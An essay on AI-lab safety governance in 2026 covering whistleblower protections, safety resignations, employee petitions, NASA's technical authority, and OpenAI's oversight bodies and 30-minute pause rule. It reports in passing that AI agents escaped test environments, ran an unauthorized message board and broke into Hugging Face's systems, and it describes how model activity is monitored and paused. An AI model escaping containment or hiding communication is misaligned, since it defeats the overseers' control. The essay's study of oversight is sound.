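Recent litigation might help show that a fear of serious harm was reasonable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state sued under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so a victory would not establish a breach of SB 53. The researchers would also have to show what they themselves knew at the time.

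Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The burden of proof then moves to the company, which has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. OpenAI could hardly meet that standard with phrases like "pattern of misconduct". It would have to produce the policies, messages and records of comparable cases, which it has so far kept private.

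### The objection to wide disclosure rights

Extending legal protection to disclosures made to outside evaluators, or to anyone at all, would carry risks because some of what safety staff know is dangerous. An account of how agents escaped from a test environment could help someone else's agents escape. An employee may misjudge which details are harmless, each new recipient gives thieves another target, and nobody can take a disclosure back. A right to disclose whatever an employee sincerely thinks is important would also protect sincere employees who are careless about what they reveal.

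The dismissed researchers gave an example themselves when they complained that the article in The Information had damaged their work. A rival that believes OpenAI has gained an advantage from a less monitorable design presumably has more reason to build one, so a leak meant to warn about such designs could speed up their spread.

This is a strong argument against protecting every disclosure to the press. It is a weaker argument against protecting disclosures to an evaluator that the developer has already chosen and given access to its records, because the developer has accepted most of the risk. A law could protect only these disclosures, if the evaluator kept the material secure and the employee sent only what was needed to explain the danger. Experts like Greenblatt would be a harder case, because an employee may have good reason to trust them, but their access depends on a particular investigation.

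The argument hardly applies to reports to a regulator, which can keep information secret and has powers that an evaluator lacks. Regulators may also badly need such reports. The Attorney General of California alleged that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may well dispute this. But if a state with the power to demand documents can't get a full list of incidents from a developer, it will depend on employees who know what it should ask for.

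## Resigning, threatening to resign and speaking in public

Employees who can't get anyone to take a danger seriously may stop reporting it and resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how such departures affect the organization. He called leaving "exit" and trying to change an organization from within "voice". Economists mostly trusted exit to correct bad firms, because losing customers costs a firm money and forces its managers to improve.

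Hirschman started from a case where losing customers had not made an organization improve. Nigeria's state railway ran badly even though it had to compete with trucks. The shippers who cared most about reliability had switched to trucks, and they would have complained loudest if they had been stuck with the railway. Because the government covered the railway's losses, their departure removed its strongest critics without putting much financial pressure on it.

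### Exit, voice and loyalty

Resignation strengthens internal criticism mainly as a threat. Managers have a reason to listen to a critic who has somewhere else to go and whose departure would hurt the company. They also need to know what would make the critic stay, and they don't learn that when someone resigns without saying why.

Exit weakens an organization when the people who care most about quality leave first. Hirschman's example was parents who move their children from a bad state school to a private one. Had they stayed, they would have fought hardest to improve the state school.

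In his account, loyalty is an attachment that makes members put off leaving when things get worse. It gives them time to use voice and a reason to try. A loyal member's threat to leave also carries more weight, because everyone knows that person would rather stay. But managers can ignore members who are so loyal that they would never leave.

Hirschman also described a problem that matters a great deal for AI. Unlike a customer who switches to another brand of washing machine, someone who leaves an organization whose decisions affect everybody still has to live with the results, and may reasonably stay to prevent something worse. He thought this reason for staying was also a convenient excuse. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration and became its recognized doubters. Johnson greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubters felt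 they had done their duty, and their colleagues could discount their objections because they knew in advance what those would be.

### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

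Before he left, Amodei had tried to influence OpenAI from within by pressing for the clause under which it would stop competing with a developer that was closer to building AGI safely. In a 2024 podcast interview, he denied that he had left over the Microsoft deal or commercialization, and said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. OpenAI publicly said it supported the move, and it does not seem to have offered any policy change to keep the group.

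The departure changed the industry more than it changed OpenAI. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the new company reasoned that a laboratory that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise laboratories that care less will set the standard. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. OpenAI had lost several of the people most likely to object to a release and gained a competitor that gave it a reason to hurry. But safety researchers who remained at OpenAI now had an obvious place to go, so their threats to leave became more believable.

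### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had joined OpenAI hoping that it would invest more in safety research as its models became more capable, and resigned after concluding that it would not.

The signatories wanted to make voice possible for people still in their jobs. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Whistleblower laws didn't help enough, because they focused on illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They made four requests:

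| What they asked of AI companies | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no threats to vested equity over it | OpenAI had dropped its own terms shortly before the letter |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which need not lead to an independent body |
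| Freedom to raise concerns in public and with outside bodies, if trade secrets stay protected | Many researchers criticize AI companies on X, but the limits are unclear |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other processes have failed | California's SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public |

The signatories limited the last request, accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should try it first.

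OpenAI responded by defending its safety record. The letter may have contributed to California's law, which took effect 19 months later, but others were also campaigning for whistleblower protection.

The list of signatories is also evidence of how risky employees thought it was to speak. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, still worked for one of the companies the letter addressed.

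### February 2026

Several people left leading developers within about a week in February 2026, and some explained why in public. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry. Sharma did not name a decision that Anthropic could have reversed, so it is hard to say how the company could have answered his concerns.

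Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific. She announced her resignation in the New York Times and objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot things they would tell few people, and that advertising revenue would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI said that it would label advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. That reply described the current policy, but Hitzig was predicting that the policy would not last.

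*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described the week as one in which researchers responsible for building guardrails had publicly walked away. That description fits Sharma better than some of the others. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left with friendly messages and no stated complaint about safety, and Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. The same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and described its work as wrapping up. A count of safety resignations would vary a lot depending on which of these cases it included.

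Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have changed a policy because of the February resignations. The people who left were unhappy, but no group of colleagues threatened to follow them at either company.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

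Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that people under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He warned about incentives that many outsiders could already see, and he revealed no hidden incident.

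The posts had about 169 million views within five days, compared with about 1 million for Sharma's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). The blogger attributed this to the response of people who still worked at the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

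Other things helped the posts spread. Models at both companies had broken out of test environments that summer, and the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Still, the endorsements gave the posts credibility that Coxon could not have given them alone. Critics could point out that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and did not work on alignment, but neither objection applied to Hubinger.

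*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that neither company responded at first. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

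Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that the real dispute was about who should control the technology, and that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

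This is a little too harsh, because Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). However, it's not clear how much of this Coxon caused, because the evaluator METR had already started examining Anthropic's internal data in mid-August, weeks before he resigned.

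In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). By that estimate, Anthropic would have to roughly halve its pace just to return to that of 2025, though a comparison with the previous year cannot show whether it slowed down after the essay.

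Coxon and Hubinger held similar views of the risk, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Hubinger stayed for a reason Hirschman described, that leaving would not make the danger go away. Anthropic justifies its own existence similarly, by arguing that less careful developers would take its place. Both arguments may be right, but neither includes a point at which to stop. An employee who relies on this reasoning could guard against becoming the company's Mr. Stop-the-Bombing by writing down in advance what would make them resign.

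### Why a few researchers have so much leverage

Leading AI researchers who threaten to resign are harder to replace than most employees because there are so few of them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

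Researchers' leverage comes from more than their scarcity. When one leaves, a rival usually benefits, because the researcher remembers which training methods failed and California courts rarely enforce noncompete agreements. A small team's choices can also determine whether a very expensive training run succeeds. And researchers who are already rich can criticize their employer without worrying about living expenses.

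Staff outside safety can have this leverage too. A capability researcher who thinks a launch is reckless may have a lot of it, while a junior evaluator or an ethics worker has little. Safety staff gain the most when they persuade capability researchers, which may be one reason the companies found Coxon, a pretraining researcher, so hard to ignore.

Researchers can also use their leverage against oversight. When OpenAI's employees threatened to quit over Altman's removal in November 2023, the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them. They got Altman reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

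### The "pacing the frontier" petition

In late July 2026, employees of several developers asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprinted the text and stressed that it asked for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, 867 of them by name, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Coxon was one of the signatories, and the total later passed 1,300.

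Most of the signatories were willing to be named, unlike the OpenAI employees who backed the Right to Warn letter. But signing was much safer this time, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and the request was addressed to a government. Employees who signed the same petition as their leaders were hardly dissenting. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi thought the vagueness was justified by the number and seniority of the people it attracted.

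The petition's main effect inside the companies was probably to show employees how many colleagues shared their concern. Someone who has worried privately for a year learns that hundreds of others are worried too, including several more senior people. This makes it easier to raise the next objection and to imagine leaving together.

### A donation and two state bills

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Some OpenAI researchers openly criticized the pledge. At the end of September 2026, news came out that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg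 Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to describe how the pressure had built up. A headline in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) attributed the retreat to fear of losing talent to Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic's founders had given their old colleagues bargaining power by leaving. The victory was limited, since the committee kept the first $25 million and the midterm elections were about five weeks away.

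Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

OpenAI explained the shifts differently. A spokesperson told Curi that the company had a lot of internal debate, but that what it saw in its own technology "ultimately drives our policy positions". People close to the companies told her that as public hostility to AI grew and safety incidents drew attention, executives came to see some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it in their favour. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that executives supported pacing because a race costing billions may not be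 the best sales pitch.

All of these pressures peaked within the same few months, so timing can't separate their effects. The donation is better evidence of employees' influence than the bills are, because Brockman explained himself to staff and a company that only expected regulation would still have benefited from friendly candidates. For the bills, it would help to compare OpenAI with developers whose researchers were quieter. If those companies changed their positions on the same bills at the same time, politics is probably the better explanation. The dates of internal drafts would also show whether OpenAI's policy staff had decided to support the California bill before employees began pressing for it.

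There are limits to what employees can achieve this way. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang the day after the news about Brockman's donation.

### Leavers who join a competitor

People who resign over safety often go to another AI developer. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a public warning about its priorities, was working at Anthropic when he signed the petition. Daniel M Ziegler, who also signed from Anthropic, is probably the Daniel Ziegler who had signed the Right to Warn letter as a former OpenAI employee. A sceptic can say that such people moved for a better job and cited safety because it made them look good.

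A resignation is weaker evidence of concern about safety when the person joins a competitor, because they may have given up nothing by leaving. Their stated reason may still be true. A researcher who has lost confidence in one company but still wants to do safety work would naturally look for another with the necessary models and computers, which few organizations outside the industry have.

A departure is better evidence of sincerity when the employee gives something up. Kokotajlo was willing to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested and said he was leaving the industry. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, but he had criticized both companies equally. However, someone can sincerely give up a fortune over a mistaken forecast.

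To test this objection, a researcher would need records for everyone who left, including those who said nothing. The most useful items would be

- where each person went, and the change in pay;
- how much unvested equity each one gave up;
- whether the person had raised the same concern internally before receiving a job offer;
- how often capability researchers of similar seniority left, and for which companies.

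Departures of safety staff are weak evidence of a safety problem if they leave at the same rate as comparable colleagues, for the same employers and similar raises. If they leave more often, accept less money and have a record of earlier objections, the sceptic's explanation becomes hard to defend. Public career profiles could show where people went, but only the companies have most of the other data.

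### The people who remain

Repeated departures could also leave a company with a larger share of staff who agree with it. Suppose 40 of 100 safety researchers think their employer is reckless. If 30% of those critics and 10% of the others leave each year and nobody replaces them, the critics' share falls to about 24% after three years. An executive could then truthfully say that the safety team had become more comfortable with the company's approach, even though nobody had changed their mind.

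The petition gives weak evidence of such sorting. thezvi quoted a count by Andrew Trask in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's. That difference would fit with worried people having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic since 2020. But Anthropic has also recruited worried people from the start, and its chief executive signed, both of which could also have raised its share. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include many people who don't do research.

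Other evidence suggests that the loss of internal critics is far from complete. After almost six years of departures, OpenAI still had hundreds of employees willing to sign and researchers willing to attack its president's donation. Fast hiring may explain this, because new employees bring the same doubts as the people who left. If so, a company could run short of critics when its hiring slows, even if it treats them no worse than before.

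Because the signatories are named, someone could check in July 2027 how many of the 867 still work for the same employer and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. A higher departure rate among signatories would support the selection hypothesis, although the petition was so mild that many of them may not disagree with their employer. Repeated anonymous surveys would be a better test if they tracked the same people from year to year. Without individual records, researchers could not tell whether a more favourable average meant that critics had left, that they had changed their minds, or that new recruits were more optimistic.

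## Independent authority to stop a project

Employees who threaten to resign can change a company's course only while the company fears losing them. A person or body with authority to stop a project doesn't need to make such a threat. AI developers have set up several safety bodies since 2023, but some can only give advice, and others answer to the executives whose projects they review.

### What makes an authority independent

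Independence has four main parts, and a reviewing body can have some without the others. It needs a budget that the people it reviews can't cut. It needs to report to someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule. Its members need to be able to refuse approval without hurting their careers, which depends on who appoints them, who can remove them and where they hope to work next. It needs its own access to information, because even an honest reviewer can miss a danger if a project manager chooses what they see.

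Access to information often conflicts with the other three. A university professor on a company's board owes nothing to the product team, but won't be there when an evaluator first sees a strange result. An employee who is there probably hopes for a promotion at the company.

Authorities also differ in what they can do. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. Someone with a veto can block a decision that requires their consent, such as a launch. Someone with the power to halt work can immediately stop something already running, even if people still disagree about whether to stop it. A veto over releases would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment in July 2026, because nobody was asking to release them.

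### NASA's technical authority

Before the Columbia accident in 2003, the shuttle program paid for much of the shuttle's safety work, so its managers influenced how much got done. The program also decided which foam strikes counted as anomalies.

The accident's investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The investigators modeled it partly on the US Navy's submarine program, which tightened its rules after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. In that program, a manager can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has found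 acceptable.

NASA set up its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, shortly before the investigators published their report. The center does its own tests and analyses of risky projects, and anyone at NASA can bring it a concern. It has a separate budget from headquarters and good access to information, but it only gives advice. Its first director, Ralph Roe, had run the shuttle program's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight. He knew the shuttle extremely well, but his old job also made some people doubt that he was the right person to lead an independent check on it.

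NASA tried one version of the technical authority in 2005 and soon replaced it with the version it has used, with revisions, ever since. It works roughly as follows:

1. A project that can't meet a technical requirement asks for a waiver.
2. An engineer or safety official who holds technical authority, and whose pay does not come from the project's budget, agrees or refuses.
3. If they disagree, the project manager and the official each take the matter to the next level of their own chain of command.
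4. The manager may continue at his or her own risk in the meantime, but has to tell the next level.
5. The last appeal is to NASA's administrator.

When people's lives are at risk, the safety authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people taking it must consent, and the project manager must formally accept it. The safety authority therefore has a veto, but the veto can be appealed, and because work can continue during the appeal, it is weaker than a power to halt work at once. The investigators had wanted an authority with no responsibility for the schedule, but the last appeal goes to the administrator, who is responsible for both the schedule and safety.

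### Discovery's launch in 2006

In July 2005, the shuttle Discovery flew the first mission after the loss of Columbia. A large piece of foam came off its fuel tank but missed the shuttle. NASA removed the part of the tank that had shed the foam, but left in place dozens of smaller foam ramps that kept ice from forming on brackets. Engineers had not yet found a better design for these ramps. In its own risk assessment, NASA rated the danger from them as "probable" and "catastrophic".

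At the June 2006 review for the next flight, STS-121, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching. Both wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them and publicly explained why. He said that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle came for them, so he was risking the vehicle and not the crew. He thought "probable" overstated the danger. He also argued that a delay would create schedule pressure later, because NASA had to finish building the station before it retired the shuttle in 2010.

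Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal. They said publicly that they still wanted the redesign but agreed that the crew could get home safely. They also said that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Some foam came off the tank but did no serious damage.

The safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin's decision was right, just as earlier safe flights were weak evidence that Challenger's last launch would be safe. How he made the decision is more informative. On the eve of the Challenger launch and during Columbia's last flight, the people in charge did not hear the strongest objection, or heard a softened version of it. Griffin heard it directly from two officials who reported to him and not to the shuttle program. He answered it with reasons that anyone could check, and nobody had to pretend to agree.

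Their careers did not suffer either. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the next year and later its acting administrator, and O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011. But Charles Camarda, director of engineering at the Johnson Space Center, lost his post days before the launch. He told colleagues in an email that he had refused to give up his place on the mission management team. NASA moved him to the Engineering and Safety Center and treated the change as an ordinary reassignment. Saying no was apparently safer for two officials at headquarters than for someone lower down.

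Griffin's openness about the schedule also shows a limit of this arrangement. An administrator can weigh the schedule against a safety objection, so the arrangement depends on the administrator doing that honestly and well for every flight.

### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, and a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the advisory group reviews each new model's test results, judges whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a decision.

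The group therefore has good access to information but little else that would give it independent authority. Its members ultimately report to the people who decide on releases, and their careers depend on those people. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it does not promise to publish a recommendation that its leaders rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever rejected one. At NASA, by contrast, two votes against a launch became public within days.

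The Safety and Security Committee gained its powers in stages. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that this could invite scrutiny, because OpenAI had just dissolved its main long-term safety team. That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body that could, alongside the full board, delay a release. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, became chair.

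The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that had criticized the restructuring, sets out the terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
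- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's responsibilities went well beyond catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025), which published the interview, gave the example of a chatbot so poorly designed that it harms people's mental health.

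The committee has used its power. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to know how long the delays lasted or how serious the problems were.

Not For Private Gain found several weaknesses. The committee's members work part-time, and there was no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". All of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety"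 and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. If the other directors see the nonprofit the same way, the committee may use its legal powers sparingly.

Since then, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He will observe the corporation's board without a vote, which appears to satisfy a requirement that a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. His expertise should help the committee understand what the company's staff tell it, but staff may still not tell it everything. The public record does not show whether anyone told the committee about the agents' unauthorized message board before the Hugging Face breach.

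### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, but is closer to the company's leadership. Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer can therefore refuse to agree, though no public account describes an officer stopping a model. Both people who have held the post were co-founders with senior research or technical jobs.

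The authority of an officer who enforces a policy also depends on what the policy requires. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would be in the lead. That may be true, but the officer can no longer cite that promise when colleagues want to continue.

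The trust has less direct control, since its trustees don't review models. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the company's directors. If they thought Anthropic was behaving recklessly, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than a release does. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

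Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg recommends measures against the most severe risks. Under Google's safety framework, councils like these approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous threshold. According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one.

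| Body | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Known to have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | Nothing publicly credited to it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | No one in management, under the 2025 agreements; full terms are private | Formal requests for delay on two occasions, and other delays caused by its questions |
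| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | The officer shares decisions with the chief executive, and the board oversees both | Nothing publicly credited to the officer |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | A large majority of shareholders can change its powers | Nothing; it elects directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Google's executives | Nothing made public |

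OpenAI's committee has the strongest record in this table, partly because a lawsuit forced its chair to testify. The other bodies may have stopped projects without saying so publicly. Developers have some reason to keep this private, since disclosing a delay can reveal a secret model or a security flaw. But they could publish how often a body objected and what happened next.

### The 30-minute rule

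None of these bodies could act fast enough to interrupt a model during a test. OpenAI introduced a different arrangement in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that checks a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

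This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It would have required the responders who let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June 2026 to stop the evaluation, because the alert was real.

The person on call also needs less courage to stop a run under the rule. A junior engineer who halts an expensive run on her own judgement may worry about what her manager will say. With a rule, she can say that time ran out. She has almost none of the independence that NASA's technical authorities have, but she may not need it if everyone expects her to stop the run.

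The system could still fail to notice the behaviour, though OpenAI estimated that its current one would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents can also do a lot in an hour. They took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over a weekend, or roughly 300 an hour.

People may also become too quick to call alarms false, especially if a pause delays their own team's work. The rule covers stopping a run better than restarting one. OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not name those people. A pause gives little protection if the research team can end it an hour later. Outsiders could judge how well the rule works if OpenAI published how many severe alerts it had, how many led to a pause, and how often responders wrongly called one false.

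The company has since made stopping faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself fails. In the longer term, the company wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person, which would remove the risk that a responder hesitates.

### Superalignment and later safety teams

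A safety team can be promised resources and still depend on other people to deliver them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Besides colleagues, alignment researchers mainly need computing power, because they can't run experiments on large models without it.

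The promise did not say how much the team would get in any given month, and the team had no way to enforce it. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Morris, Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point".

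Superalignment was a research team with no veto over releases, so its end did not remove a formal check. But the case shows how a company can weaken a safety group without deciding to. Each request for computing power competes with a product or training run that has a deadline. The company can have a sensible reason for each refusal and still leave the group unable to do its work.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had lost its first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on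 reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams had come to share the work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled governance.

A company can reorganize its safety staff without retreating from safety. A separate safety team can become isolated, and evaluators who work closely with model developers may hear about problems sooner. But after a reorganization, employees may no longer know whose job it is to object. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "siloed" that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A former senior employee thought that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Both were anonymous and had left the company, but their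 complaints are about who had power and information. A reorganization can make those problems worse even if no one loses a job.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board was about as formally independent as a company's board can be. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, investors could not vote its members out, and most members held no shares in OpenAI. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

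Employees and investors wanted to know what Altman had done, but the directors gave almost no details. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees had money at stake too, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back.

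The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make employees stay. They also knew too little about the business to explain their decision convincingly, partly because they had depended on Altman for information. Griffin's decision at NASA was also controversial, but he gave his staff reasons they could accept or dispute, whereas a board that gives no reasons is asking employees to trust it over a chief executive they see every day.

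It is unclear whether the episode was a dispute about safety. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI's new board reported in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its authority. The firm also concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal. Toner and McCauley might not separate lost trust from safety in this way, since directors who are kept uninformed can't oversee safety either.

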